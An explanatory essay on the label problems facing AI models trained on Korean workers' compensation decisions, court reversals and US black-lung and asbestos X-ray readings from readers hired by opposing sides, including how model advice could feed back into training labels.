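A single agency, the Korea Workers' Compensation and Welfare Service, runs South Korea's national workers' compensation insurance. When a worker files a claim for a disease, one of the agency's committees decides whether work caused it. Claimants can sue if the agency refuses them, so some claims have two official answers, one from a committee and one from a court. Researchers have trained models on the committees' answers, and the government plans an AI system that would use past decisions to guide new ones. Meanwhile, the agency has been losing a growing share of its court cases.

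### How a committee decides

The agency first investigates the claimant's working conditions. For some diseases it also requires a special examination or an epidemiological investigation. The examination adds 166 days on average and the epidemiological investigation adds 604, according to Financial News' *Reduce the average processing time for occupational disease claims* (2025). An Occupational Disease Judgment Committee then reviews the evidence and decides whether the disease is work-related. Its written decision gives the facts it accepts, its reasoning and its conclusion.

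For heart and brain diseases such as strokes and heart attacks, the committees apply criteria that the Ministry of Employment and Labor publishes. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an AI Model to Determine the Relationship between Cerebrovascular Disease*, summarise the criteria for long-term overwork:

| Average working week before the illness | Aggravating factors | Link to work |
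|---|---|---|
| Over 60 hours for 12 weeks, or over 64 for 4 weeks | None needed | Strong |
| Over 52 hours for 12 weeks | At least one | Strong |
| Over 52 hours for 12 weeks | None | Grows with the hours |
| 52 hours or less for 12 weeks | Several in combination | Increased |

The seven aggravating factors are unpredictable work, shift work, too few days off, a harmful environment, heavy physical work, frequent travel across time zones, and high mental strain. Committees also consider sudden events just before the illness and whether hours or workload rose by 30% in the week before it.

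Each hour worked between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. counts as 1.3 hours. A guard who works 48 hours a week, 12 of them at night, has a counted week of 36 + 12 × 1.3 = 51.6 hours. If 14 of the 48 hours are at night, the count is 34 + 14 × 1.3 = 52.2 hours, and shift work alone is enough to make the link strong. For workers at or below 52 hours, the criteria give no number, so the committee has to judge how many factors, and how severe, make up for the shorter hours.

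### Suicide claims in eight regions

Suicide claims require even more judgment from the committees, because the person who could best describe the strain is dead. From January to September 2024 the committees allowed 27 of 80 such claims, or 34%. Asia Business Daily's *Declining Approval Rates for Occupational Suicide Cases... Inconsistent Judgments Across Regions* reports that the rates varied widely by region. The Seoul Northern committee allowed 73%, Seoul Southern 43%, Gyeongin 30%, Daejeon 24%, Gyeongnam 20%, Gwangju 18% and Busan 11%. Daegu decided two claims and refused both.

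These rates are based on very few claims, an average of ten per committee. If a committee decided ten claims and allowed each with the national probability of 34%, its rate would fall between 10% and 60% about 96% of the time. Six of the eight rates are in that range. Daegu's isn't, but Daegu decided only two claims, and a committee would refuse both 44% of the time at the national rate. Only Seoul Northern's rate clearly stands out, and one unusual rate among eight is weaker evidence of a real difference than it would be if there were only one committee.

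The agency says its investigations found causes unrelated to work. If so, the regions may have received different claims. Kwon Dong-hee, a labour attorney, blames the regional committees, arguing that they lack the understanding these claims require. The agency expanded from one committee to eight in 2021 to speed up decisions. The approval rate fell from 65% in 2020 to 52% in 2021 and kept falling, which fits Kwon's account but doesn't prove it. Workload may matter too, since the committees' 111 staff handled about 167 cases each in 2023. The agency could distinguish between these explanations by sending the same files to several committees and comparing their decisions.

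If a model were trained on these decisions without the committee's name, its predictions would reflect an average across the eight committees. The older decisions would also make it predict a higher approval rate than the current one.

Most suicides that might qualify for compensation have no ruling to use as a label. Korean police attributed 395 suicides in 2023 to problems at work, but the agency received only 85 suicide claims. The police figure isn't a legal finding that the deaths were work-related, but the families who file are probably not typical of all those who could.

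### Predicting refusals from basic records

The largest of the Korean models covers both diseases and injuries. In *Status and prediction of disapproval of the Korean workers' compensation insurance*, Choi, Lee and Lee (2023) used basic data on the worker, the job and the claim from 42,219 cases to predict which claims the agency would refuse. They applied two machine-learning methods and logistic regression, and they describe the model's performance as good for diseases and moderate for injuries. These ratings reflect how well the model separates refused claims from allowed ones, not whether the refusals were right.

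Women, younger workers, and technicians and associate professionals had a higher risk of refusal. These groups may have filed weaker claims, worked in jobs whose hazards researchers have studied less, or met stricter adjudicators. Each explanation could produce the same pattern in the records, so a model could predict the refusals equally well whichever is true. If the model uses sex or age, it may rate two workers' claims differently even when their jobs and diseases are the same.

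Choi and colleagues suggest that refused conditions have little evidence linking them to work, or that occupational health research is lacking, and they do not treat a refusal as proof that work was not the cause. The second possibility matters for training because a lack of research is a reason to be uncertain about the cause, not a finding against the worker. They also write that insurance cannot cover every disease or injury because resources are limited. They expect their results to help make claims management more efficient, but a model used for that purpose would give weak claims and poorly studied ones the same high risk of refusal.

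### A language model for heart and brain disease

Oh and colleagues wanted to help workers, many of whom cannot tell whether a stroke or heart attack might count as work-related. They trained Polyglot-ko-5.8B, a Korean language model, on 800 written committee decisions from 2021 and tested it on another 200. The committees had allowed 70 of the test claims and refused 130.

To prepare the data, a second language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, reduced the facts in each decision to working hours, recent changes at work and aggravating factors, then rewrote them as a question from the worker. The Korean model was trained to answer with the committee's reasoning and conclusion. The researchers compared three versions of the model on the same 200 questions and counted non-answers as errors.

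| Version of the model | Matched the committee | Gave no answer | Accuracy | Accuracy in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 120 | 37 | 60% | 61% |
| Medical facts and legal criteria | 134 | 26 | 67% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 800 decisions | 182 | 0 | 91% | 87.4% |

Cross-validation repeats the training and testing on ten different splits of the data, so 87.4% is the more dependable figure. A model that predicted refusal for every claim would score 65%, nearly as much as the version given the criteria but no decisions. The best version's 91% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80. That version matched 95% of the committees' refusals and 84% of their approvals. It therefore predicted refusal for 11 of the 70 approved claims, and a worker given such a prediction before filing might never file.

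The test was easier than real use would be because the questions came from facts the committee had already accepted. This is a form of leakage, since a worker at home wouldn't have the committee's findings. One training question states that the worker had no aggravating factors, and the matching answer gives their absence as a reason for refusal. In a real dispute, the worker may believe the job was a severe mental strain while the employer denies it. Writing "no aggravating factors" in the question settles that dispute in advance.

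Many of the questions also had fairly obvious answers. *뇌심혈관 질환과 업무 환경의 연관성 판단을 위한 AI 모델의 개발* (오, 2023), a Yonsei University master's thesis that reports an earlier version of the same study, lists the test questions in an appendix. Of the first 18, ten describe an average week below 52 hours over 12 weeks and mention no aggravating factor, and three describe more than 60 hours. The hours nearly determine the answer in those 13.

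### What the physician added

The stated aim of both the thesis and the later paper is to compare the model with expert judgment, but a physician in occupational medicine commented only on some of the model's answers that differed from the committee's, three in the thesis and five in the paper. Neither work reports how often the physician agreed with the model or the committee. To measure that, physicians would have had to judge all 200 files without seeing either answer. The physician also did not comment on the 182 answers that matched the committee's, although the model and the committee could both have been wrong in some of those cases.

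The paper and the thesis give different scores for what appears to be the same result of 182 matches. Oh and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.84 and an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 0.87. The thesis reports 0.95 and 0.93. The paper's counts produce the thesis's two figures if the model is scored on detecting refusals instead of approvals. The thesis's precision of 0.84 doesn't match the counts either way. A reader who saw only "sensitivity 0.95" could easily think the model found nearly all the successful claims.

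The comments are still useful because they show different kinds of error. In one case, the worker averaged 54 hours a week and reported mental strain. That is a strong link under the published criteria, and the committee allowed the claim, but the model refused it. In another, the model gave working hours that were not in the question. These are plain mistakes by a small model, and a stronger one could avoid them.

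In a third case, the committee and the physician disagreed about whether a worker's hours had risen by at least 30% in the last week. The worker had done 57.5 hours that week, and the committee accepted this as a large enough rise. The physician multiplied the four-week average of 48 hours by 1.3, got about 62, and concluded that the rise was too small. But the study's own training example compares the last week with the 12-week average, which was 42 hours and 39 minutes, so about 55.4 hours would have been enough. Better models would not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on which weeks count as normal.

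In a fourth case, the worker averaged 44 hours a week and had two aggravating factors. The committee refused the claim and the model allowed it. The physician thought chronic overwork was hard to establish and said the model hadn't learned how severe the factors were. The model's answer counts as an error because the committee's decision is the reference standard, though the criteria leave such claims to judgment.

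Oh and colleagues are less careful than Choi and colleagues about what a refusal means. The model's output is a legal status, "not recognised as an occupational disease", but they describe it as identifying the link between work and disease. They acknowledge that the model does not account for health history and habits such as smoking, which also affect the risk. A worker could reasonably take a negative result as medical advice that the job was harmless, when it only predicts what a committee would decide.

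### The 2025 plan and the faster decisions of 2026

In September 2025 the Ministry of Employment and Labor announced a plan to reduce the average time for an occupational disease claim from 227.7 days to 120 by 2027. The plan includes an AI system that would provide guidelines for judging claims, based on past decisions. Financial News does not report which decisions the system would use, or whether they would include refusals that courts later cancelled.

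Most of the plan concerns procedure and staff. The agency would skip special examinations in occupations where it already has enough data, and skip epidemiological investigations where research has established the hazard, as with lung cancer in miners. It would presume a link to work in more types of claim and stop sending the committees claims where that link is already established. The ministry also promised specialised investigation units, more investigators, and public representatives to help claimants after a refusal.

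By September 2026, the average processing time for occupational disease claims, excluding hearing loss from noise, had fallen from 203.2 to 145.7 days. The newspaper article *근로복지공단, 업무상 질병 처리기간 57.5일 단축…조직혁신대상 ‘대상’* (김, 2026) reported this in November, when the agency won an award for the improvement. Processing time for musculoskeletal diseases fell from 195.2 to 127.5 days, even though the agency handled 44% more of those claims.

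The agency credits AI and several other changes for faster claims handling. It also created units for particular diseases, hired specialists, wrote standard investigation guides for 32 occupations and simplified epidemiological investigations. *산재 처리기간 줄인다…근로복지공단 “내년 말까지 120일 이내”* (김, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Park Seung-heup, credited the specialised units and standardised job descriptions when he explained the faster handling of musculoskeletal claims to parliament in October. The published figures compare one period with another, and all these changes happened together, so the figures cannot show how many days AI saved.

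Other reports describe more specific uses. The agency uses AI to predict how long an injured worker will need treatment, and the average time to process a treatment plan fell from 5.7 to 1.9 days (김, *산재 진료계획서 처리 5.7일→1.9일…근로복지공단, ‘올해의 혁신 서비스’ 수상*, 2026). It also uses AI to find benefits it owes but hasn't paid (김, *근로복지공단, AI로 미지급 산재보험급여 찾아 지급…‘내부통제혁신상’ 수상*, 2026). Neither tool judges whether work caused a disease, and none of these reports describes the promised guidance system in operation.

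Even without AI, the new procedures will change the labels. Committees used to approve a miner's lung cancer claim after an individual investigation, but under a presumption, approval may depend mainly on the job and the diagnosis. If straightforward claims also bypass the committees, the committees' remaining cases will be harder on average. A developer who pooled decisions from before and after the change could mistake this shift in cases for a change in how strictly the committees judge.

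### Why the courts reverse the agency

The agency lost 13.6% of its administrative lawsuits in 2023 and 21.0% in 2026 up to August, according to *산재 행정소송 패소율 21%로 상승…“업무시간보다 업무부담 살펴야”* (김, 2026). Courts have cancelled 1,475 of its decisions since 2023. Over the same period, the approval rate for all work injury and disease claims fell from 89.0% to 81.5%.

The two trends may be related. The agency's refusal rate rose by about two thirds, from 11.0% to 18.5%. If the additional refusals include stronger claims, more refused claims will succeed in court even if judges haven't changed their approach. A change in the courts, or in which claimants sue, could also raise the agency's loss rate. The agency still avoids a loss in nearly four out of five court cases, so the figures don't show that most of its contested refusals are wrong.

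The office of Park Jeong, a lawmaker in the governing Democratic Party, collected 34 judgments, seven of them from the Supreme Court, on whether overwork had caused a heart or brain disease, and built an AI model to predict the outcomes. The office concluded that the agency and the courts disagreed because working hours were decisive for the agency, while the courts also gave weight to shift work, too few days off and mental strain.

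This account is plausible, but 34 judgments are too few to compare so many factors precisely. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor in a model. Even if the outcomes split evenly, there would be only 17 of each, enough for one or two factors. The ministry's list has seven, in addition to hours. Some of the judgments also came from a public legal database, and such databases tend to over-represent rulings of legal interest.

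The court also sees a skewed sample of claims. Suppose the agency allowed the claims of 50 people who worked over 60 hours a week and refused the claims of 50 who worked under 52. Only the second group would have a reason to sue, so the court would see nobody with long hours. It could distinguish the claims it saw only by other factors, such as shifts or days off. An analyst who studied the judgments would conclude that hours mattered little to the court, even if the court would have allowed every claim from the first group because of the hours.

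The same selection makes it hard to study the agency's decisions. If claimants brought all 34 cases, the agency had refused every one, so there were no approvals for comparison. The office could learn from the judgments what reasons the agency gave, but not how much weight the agency gives hours across all its decisions. A fairer test would be to have judges or lawyers decide a random sample of committee files, including both allowed and refused claims, without seeing the committee's decisions.

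The agency has good reasons to rely on hours. Its committees decided 18,523 cases in 2023, and hours are easier to verify than mental strain. A numerical threshold also helps committees in Seoul and Busan treat similar workers alike. Claimants can reply that the ministry's criteria also cover claims at or below 52 hours, and that a committee ignores part of the rule if it refuses these claims only because the hours are short.

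### The Supreme Court and the shift worker

In November 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case of this kind. A man who had worked alternating day and night shifts for about 12 years died of a brain haemorrhage. He had managed facilities at a hotel, according to 서울신문's *주52시간 안 넘었어도… 대법 “교대근무자 뇌출혈 사망, 산재로 봐야”* (2026). His average hours were below the level in the ministry's criteria. The Supreme Court overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. 이데일리's *주 52시간 못 채워도 산재 가능…대법 "교대근무·작업환경 함께 살펴야"* (2026) reports the court's view that irregular shifts and a harmful environment together could still make the death work-related.

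The ruling supports part of Park's analysis, since the highest court gave weight to shifts and working conditions when the hours fell short. It also shows that judges disagree, so a developer who uses "the court's answer" as a label has to choose which court and which stage of the case to use.

Hours don't explain every dispute either. 이데일리's *18년간 식당 조리업무 하다 숨진 70대…法 "업무상 재해"* (2026) reports that another court that month recognised the death of a restaurant cook in their seventies as work-related. The cook had averaged more than 57 hours a week and had worked more than ten days in a row. The case ended up in court even though those hours are well above 52 and too few days off is on the ministry's list.

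### Court reversals as a second reference standard

When a court reverses a refusal, a developer has a second official answer for the same claim. The court is independent of the agency and has more authority over what the law requires. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a past refusal based only on a work week under 52 hours is a poor label. A developer could search the old decisions for refusals with short hours and multiple aggravating factors, and ask qualified people to review them. This search would find the fourth case in the Yonsei study, which had 44 hours and two factors. The ruling does not establish that that worker should have won, because it does not set how much strain is enough.

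Reversals are much less useful for estimating how many refusals are wrong. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 claimants sue and 21 win. Nobody knows how the courts would have ruled on the other 900, so the share of refusals they would reverse could be anywhere from 2.1% to 92.1%. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but to narrow the range, an analyst would need to know how claimants who sue differ from those who don't. They could differ in money, legal help and the strength of their claims.

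A worker whose claim succeeds has no reason to appeal, so court reversals reveal mistaken refusals but almost never mistaken approvals. If a developer corrected the training labels using reversals alone, almost every correction would favour claimants, and the employers who fund the insurance could fairly object. A court that reversed a refusal may also have had evidence that the committee lacked, as in Anna Berg's appeal.

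Park proposes that the agency build a model to estimate whether a court would recognise a claim, and send cases the agency would probably lose back to the committee. He argues that this would save legal costs. The agency's annual cost of lost cases rose from about 1.59 billion won in 2022 to 2.81 billion in 2025. The effect on workers would depend heavily on what the model predicts. Predicting which claims would win *if the claimant sued* could help a worker who can't afford a lawyer. But if the model predicts which refusals will cost the agency money, its predictions would also depend on who is likely to sue, which would direct second hearings to claimants with more resources.

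Models built under the ministry's plan and Park's could also give conflicting advice. If a shift worker with a 50-hour week filed a claim, a model trained on committee decisions might recommend refusing it, while one trained on court judgments might recommend approving it. Scoring a model against both sets of answers would at least show the conflict, but someone with legal authority would still have to resolve it.

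### How a model's advice can become its next training data

A guidance system trained on committee decisions would influence later decisions, which could then become training data. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose committees allow 40% of a certain class of claims, so that a model trained on their decisions, with a 50% cut-off, recommends refusing them all. The adjudicators follow it in half of the next 1,000 claims and decide the rest as before:

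new approval rate = 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 40% = 20%.

The next set of labels therefore contains 200 approvals instead of 400, although neither the claims nor the law has changed. The model also appears to have improved, because its advice to refuse every claim matches 800 of the 1,000 new decisions, up from 600 of the earlier 1,000.

The rate after that depends on the adjudicators. If they keep following the model's advice in half the claims and allowing 40% of the others, the rate stays at 20%. If they come to see 20% as normal and apply it to the claims they decide themselves, the rate falls to 10% in the next round. It also falls to 10% if they trust the model more because it seems better, and follow it in three quarters of the claims. If committees had instead allowed 60% at the start, the model would recommend approving every claim, and the rate would rise to 80%.

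Appeals would correct only a little of this. Suppose 5% of refused claimants sue and 21% of those win. The 600 refusals before the model would lead to about six reversals and the 800 afterwards to about eight, so 200 more refusals would add only about two reversals. The agency could protect itself better by recording whether the adjudicator saw the model's advice before deciding. In the illustration, it would still see a 40% approval rate among the 500 claims that adjudicators decided independently.

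No published evidence shows this happening in Korea. The approval rate fell between 2023 and 2026, but that figure includes injuries, and the fall overlapped with a 2.7-fold rise in disease claims over five years. Approval of suicide claims had already dropped from 65% to 34% before the ministry announced its AI plan, so a steep decline can occur without such a system.

The agency's new ethics charter comes with seven principles, one of which warns staff against relying too much on AI, and 99.5% of employees have completed training in AI ethics, as 김 reported in *근로복지공단, ‘AI 윤리준수기관’ 확인마크 획득…임직원 99.5% 윤리교육 이수* (2026). The agency can tell whether that training works only if it measures how often committees depart from the system's advice and how those claims fare in court.

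## Chest X-rays in black lung and asbestos claims: readers hired by each side

Korea's committees and courts sometimes disagreed because they had different evidence or weighed it differently. In US dust-disease claims, physicians' readings of chest X-rays differ greatly depending on which side hired them, even though the physicians look at the same film, use the same scale and have passed the same examination.

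*Pneumoconiosis* is lung damage from inhaled dust. It is called black lung in coal miners and asbestosis when the dust is asbestos. On an X-ray it appears as small, scattered marks called opacities, which can be faint enough that two careful readers disagree about whether they are there.

### The scale and its readers

The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes a scale for these films along with a set of standard X-rays. The reader puts a worker's film beside the standards and judges the density of the small opacities, from category 0 (normal) to category 3. The reader writes the chosen category first, then the category that was the closest alternative. Welch (2003) explained the notation to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. A film marked 1/1 is one that the reader considered only as a 1, while 1/0 means that the reader chose 1 after considering 0. The full scale has twelve grades:

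0/−, 0/0, 0/1, 1/0, 1/1, 1/2, 2/1, 2/2, 2/3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/+

Readers grade opacities larger than 1 cm separately, as A, B or C. In coal miners, opacities this large indicate progressive massive fibrosis, the severe form of black lung.

Compensation proceedings often treat 1/0 as the lowest grade consistent with pneumoconiosis, according to *Chest Radiography*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Two readers who give 0/1 and 1/0 have weighed the same two categories and narrowly preferred different ones, but the 0/1 reading counts against the claim and the 1/0 reading supports it. The ILO warns that its scale does not set a level at which compensation is payable.

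A *B reader* is a physician who has passed an examination in this scale. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency within the CDC, runs it. Attfield and Petsonk of NIOSH explain in *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis* (2004) that candidates classify 125 films in six hours and that historically only about half have passed. They add that the examination measures a reader's ability at one point in time and does not monitor how the reader classifies films in ordinary work.

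The United States has about 200 B readers, who classify chest X-rays and charge between $60 and $750 for a reading that takes five to ten minutes, according to *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*, a 2021 study of the Federal Black Lung Program by Friedman, De and colleagues. The program pays coal miners totally disabled by dust disease, and the chest X-ray is key evidence. A miner who files a claim picks a clinic from the Department of Labor's approved list, and the clinic picks a B reader for the first reading. The miner and the employer can then each ask other B readers to classify the same film, so an adjudicator may have to weigh several conflicting readings.

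### Ordinary disagreement among trained readers

Readers disagree even when neither side is paying them. J-P, Susanto and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-observer agreement and accuracy in classifying radiographs for pneumoconiosis among Asian physicians*, analysed the examination answers of 93 physicians from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. After a two-day course on the ILO scale, each physician independently classified the same 60 films.

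| What the physicians classified | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Size of large opacities | 0.65 |
| Density of small opacities (categories 0 to 3) | 0.59 |
| Presence of pleural plaques | 0.30 |
| Shape of small opacities | 0.29 |

Pleural plaques are patches of thickened tissue on the lining around the lungs, usually caused by asbestos exposure. Readers agreed much less on plaques than on the density of small opacities, so labels are less reliable for asbestos claims that rely on plaques.

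Radiologists agreed with each other more than other specialists did, with a kappa of 0.69 for density. Many of the 93 physicians had little experience of the disease, and 18% reported never having seen an X-ray that showed it. But inexperience may not explain much of the disagreement. J-P and colleagues cite an American trial in which seven B readers classified 172 coal workers' films and reached a kappa of 0.58, almost the same as the Asian physicians' kappa.

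Agreement was lower in a German study of 636 asbestos-exposed workers, also cited by J-P and colleagues, in which seven physicians had a kappa of 0.29 for density. The examination used a deliberate mixture of 20 normal films, 31 with clear opacities and nine borderline ones, which makes agreement easier than in a workforce where most films are normal or nearly so. Readers also disagree outside dust disease. The editorial *To Be (B Read) or Not to Be (B Read)* (2021) reports a kappa of 0.38 among nine radiologists looking for nodules in a lung cancer screening trial.

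### Asbestos films that plaintiffs' readers had called positive

Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins (2004) asked independent physicians to re-read chest X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. They collected 551 that B readers working for plaintiffs' lawyers had called positive, and reported results for 492. Six chest radiologists and lung specialists, also B readers, each read all 492, giving 2,952 new readings.

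AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports in *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* that the plaintiffs' readers had found abnormal lung tissue in 95.9% of the 492 films, while the consultants found it in 4.5% of their readings. The plaintiffs' readers also rated 66.5% of the films as good quality and rejected none as unreadable, while the consultants rated 33.4% as good and rejected 5%. ACSH, an advocacy group, reports that the consultants did not know where the films had come from and were not told to look for asbestos disease.

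The lawyers used these films because the plaintiffs' readers had called them positive, so the 95.9% figure was bound to be near 100% and doesn't measure how often those readers found disease among everyone they examined. This selection could also produce a very low rate on re-reading, even if every reader were honest. Suppose lawyers screen 10,000 people with healthy lungs, and the readers wrongly call 5% of the films positive. The lawyers keep those 500 films. If the consultants also err on 5% of healthy films, independently of the first readers, they will call only about 25 of the 500 positive, or 5%.

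To distinguish honest error from bias, the researchers would have needed the films that the same readers had called negative. Dave Chervenick, a plaintiffs' lawyer, said that readers used by his firm found asbestos damage in only about 15% of cases. If the readers in the study had a similar rate, random error alone would not explain the disagreement well. The consultants found disease in 4.5% of the films that somebody had already flagged, and would presumably have found it even less often among everyone screened. The two groups would then have been applying very different thresholds.

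The study's origins are also a reason for some caution. AuntMinnie's *Part I*, a longer article on the dispute, reports that David Setter, a lawyer who defended asbestos companies, helped to initiate it. Afzal Ahmed, a B reader in West Virginia, objected that the six consultants disagreed widely about matters such as film quality. He also wanted them to re-read films they had classified earlier when working as B readers, to see whether they too tended to find too much disease. Attfield and Petsonk note that letters to the journal criticised the study's design and conclusions, and they warn that poor procedures allow bias in either direction.

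*Disparities Between Asbestosis and Silicosis Claims Generated by Litigation Screenings* describes several such re-readings and reports "error rates" of 62% to 97.5%. Those percentages are error rates only if the second readers were right. The result is serious for a developer whichever explanation is correct, because a model trained on the plaintiffs' readings would learn to call nearly all the films positive, even though six other certified readers saw almost no disease in them.

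### Black lung readings and who paid for them

Friedman and colleagues studied readings from both sides. They took every ILO classification submitted to the Federal Black Lung Program from 2000 to 2013 and removed incomplete or unidentifiable records, leaving 63,780 readings by 264 B readers, covering 37,530 miners. To find out who hired each reader, they searched 7,656 court decisions and examined up to 20 that mentioned that reader. Two researchers did this separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78.

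The table shows readers for whom one party accounted for more than half of the court records. "Simple" pneumoconiosis means small opacities at 1/0 or above, with no large ones.

| Main client | Readers | Readings | Negative | Simple pneumoconiosis | Massive fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 56 | 18,403 | 92.6% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Department of Labor | 106 | 28,753 | 58.5% | 37.4% | 4.1% |
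| Miners | 47 | 6,284 | 24.8% | 67.2% | 8.0% |

Friedman and colleagues found that each additional 10 percentage points of employer work multiplied the odds of a negative reading by 1.46, after adjusting for differences such as specialty, experience and the year of the reading. If that held across the whole range, the odds of a negative reading would be about 44 times (1.46¹⁰) as high for a reader who worked only for employers as for one who never did.

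Some readers almost always gave the same answer. Sixty-four found no pneumoconiosis in at least 95% of their readings, and those among them who worked mainly for employers made 93% of the group's readings. Another 23 found simple pneumoconiosis at least 95% of the time, but those who worked mainly for miners made only 22% of that group's readings. Together the two groups supplied about a fifth of the data.

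The readers in the table did not all see the same films. Employers have most reason to contest films that the first reader called positive, and miners those called negative, so employers' readers might be expected to see films with more disease than miners' readers do. If so, the difference in films would narrow the gap between the two sides' readers, so it would not explain why the gap is so wide.

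Withheld readings could explain part of the disagreement between the two sides' readers. The Department of Labor suspected that lawyers, especially those for employers, left out readings that hurt their case, and it later required both sides to disclose them. Suppose each reader has a 20% chance of calling a faint film positive. If a miner's lawyer orders five independent readings and submits the most favourable, the chance that the submitted reading is positive rises to 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. An employer's lawyer could do the same with negative readings. A database of submitted readings would then exaggerate the differences between readers.

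It is also unclear whether payment changes how physicians read X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, coal companies' lawyers naturally seek out doctors who already have a conservative view of what counts as black lung. To try to separate the effect of payment from the effect of this selection, Friedman and colleagues compared the first reading in each claim, which the Department of Labor pays for, with later ones. Among readers an employer had ever hired, 77.2% of first readings and 90.2% of later readings were negative. Among those a miner had ever hired, the figures were 52.3% and 48.4%.

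The 13-point difference on the employer side fits the view that payment affects readings, but the comparison pools many readers. Many of the first readings probably come from physicians who work mostly for the Department of Labor and only occasionally for employers, and many of the later ones from physicians who work mainly for employers. The percentages could therefore differ even if no physician changed how they read X-rays. A better test would compare each physician's first readings with their own later ones, particularly if the readings were of the same films.

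The distinction matters more for reform than for training. A flat fee might remove an incentive to please the client, but it wouldn't stop lawyers from choosing readers with a known tendency. A model trained on the readings would learn the same pattern whether it came from the fee or from the choice of reader.

Together, the two studies make it hard to blame only one side. Gitlin's results suggest bias among readers for asbestos plaintiffs, while the most one-sided readings in the black lung data came mostly from readers for employers. The design partly explains the difference, because Gitlin's group re-read only films from plaintiffs' lawyers and so could not have found bias among defence readers. A developer who assumed that claimants' experts exaggerate, or that companies' experts minimise, would find support in one dataset but distort the labels in the other.

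### Choosing labels for a model

Friedman and colleagues suggest that AI and newer imaging could help establish an objective standard for these films, though perhaps not resolve disputes about what caused the marks. But if a model learns from B readers' classifications, someone has to decide whose readings to use and how to settle their disagreements. The model's reported accuracy depends on both decisions.

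The share of positive labels depends even on whether each reading or each reader gets equal weight, and neither choice has a medical justification. Among readers who worked mainly for employers or mainly for miners, weighting readings equally gives employers' readers 2.9 times the weight of miners' readers, and 25% of the labels are positive. Weighting readers equally lowers that ratio to about 1.2 (56 readers to 47), and 38% of the weighted labels would be positive if each reader had their group's average rate of positive readings.

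A majority vote has the same weakness, because it would often reflect which side had ordered more readings. When readers disagreed about whether a miner had the disease, physicians who worked mainly for employers supplied two to four times as many readings as those who worked mainly for miners.

Using only the first readings, which the Department of Labor pays for, would avoid much of this problem. But the miner picks the clinic that selects the first reader, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that some miners may seek clinics with a favourable reputation. The labels would also depend heavily on a few people, since ten readers made 46% of the readings in the study.

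A panel gives more dependable labels, but the way its members settle disagreements affects the score. J-P and colleagues used a panel of 12 B readers as the reference standard for the 60 examination films, but measured how accurately physicians detected small opacities on only the 51 films where all 12 experts agreed. This is reasonable for testing whether physicians have learned the scale. A model tested the same way would score 96% if it was right on 49 of those 51 films. If it was right on only five of the other nine, its accuracy on all 60 would be 90%. Those nine are the borderline films, graded 0/1 or 1/0, where a compensation claim is most likely to be in dispute.

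Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learn2Agree* that a true label is sometimes hard to define. They train a model to agree as well as possible with all the people who labelled the data, instead of choosing a single answer. They tested the method on bone X-rays and on physiotherapists' judgments of how people with chronic pain move. Their main measure is a ratio that exceeds 1 when the model agrees with the labellers better than they agree with one another. For contested claims, a high ratio would be a weak reason to use a model, because the model could achieve it by matching the side with more readers.

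### Inferring the truth from readers' answers

A *latent-truth model* tries to do better than counting votes. It assumes that each film has a correct answer that nobody has recorded, then estimates that answer and each reader's error rates together. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. For films that are either diseased or healthy, it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess about each film, such as the share of readers who called it positive.
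2. Treat those guesses as probabilities, and use them to estimate the proportion of diseased films, each reader's sensitivity (the share of diseased films the reader calls positive) and each reader's false-positive rate (the share of healthy films the reader calls positive).
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each film is diseased.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

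Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π is the proportion of diseased films, D is the probability of getting the readers' answers from a diseased film, and H is the probability of getting them from a healthy one, then

probability of disease = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*H*).

Suppose half of all films are diseased. Two weak readers each have a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, and a strong reader has 95% and 5%. The weak readers call a film positive and the strong reader calls it negative. Then D = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and H = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152, so the probability of disease is only 11%, even though the film is positive by majority vote.

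Multiplying the readers' probabilities is correct only if the readers err independently given the truth. On a film of diseased lungs, for example, one reader's mistake must not make another's more likely. This assumption may fail when physicians with similar training miss the same faint cases, or when the same lawyers chose the physicians for the same reading habits.

### Two readers who miss the same cases

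In an invented set of 100 films, 50 show real disease. Two readers work for the employer and one for the miner. Both of the employer's readers call the same 30 films positive, all correctly. The miner's reader calls those 30 positive, along with 15 more that show disease and five that don't.

| Films | Employer's two readers | Miner's reader | Truly diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Both positive | Positive | 30 |
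| 20 | Both negative | Positive | 15 |
| 50 | Both negative | Negative | 5 |

A majority vote finds 30 of the 50 cases. With those votes as the reference standard, the miner's reader appears to have called 20 of 70 healthy films positive, a false-positive rate of 29%. The reader's true rate is five in 50, or 10%.

The latent-truth model arrives at the same answer. If it starts from the share of positive votes, the 20 disputed films each have a 33% probability of disease. After one round of steps 2 and 3 the probability is 8%, after two rounds it is 0.5%, and it continues towards zero. The final estimates are badly wrong:

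| Reader | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True false-positive rate | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer's reader | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Miner's reader | 90% | 100% | 10% | 29% |

The miner's reader is right about 90 films and each employer's reader about 80, but the estimates rank the miner's reader last. A developer who used the estimates to weight readers would give the most accurate reader the least weight.

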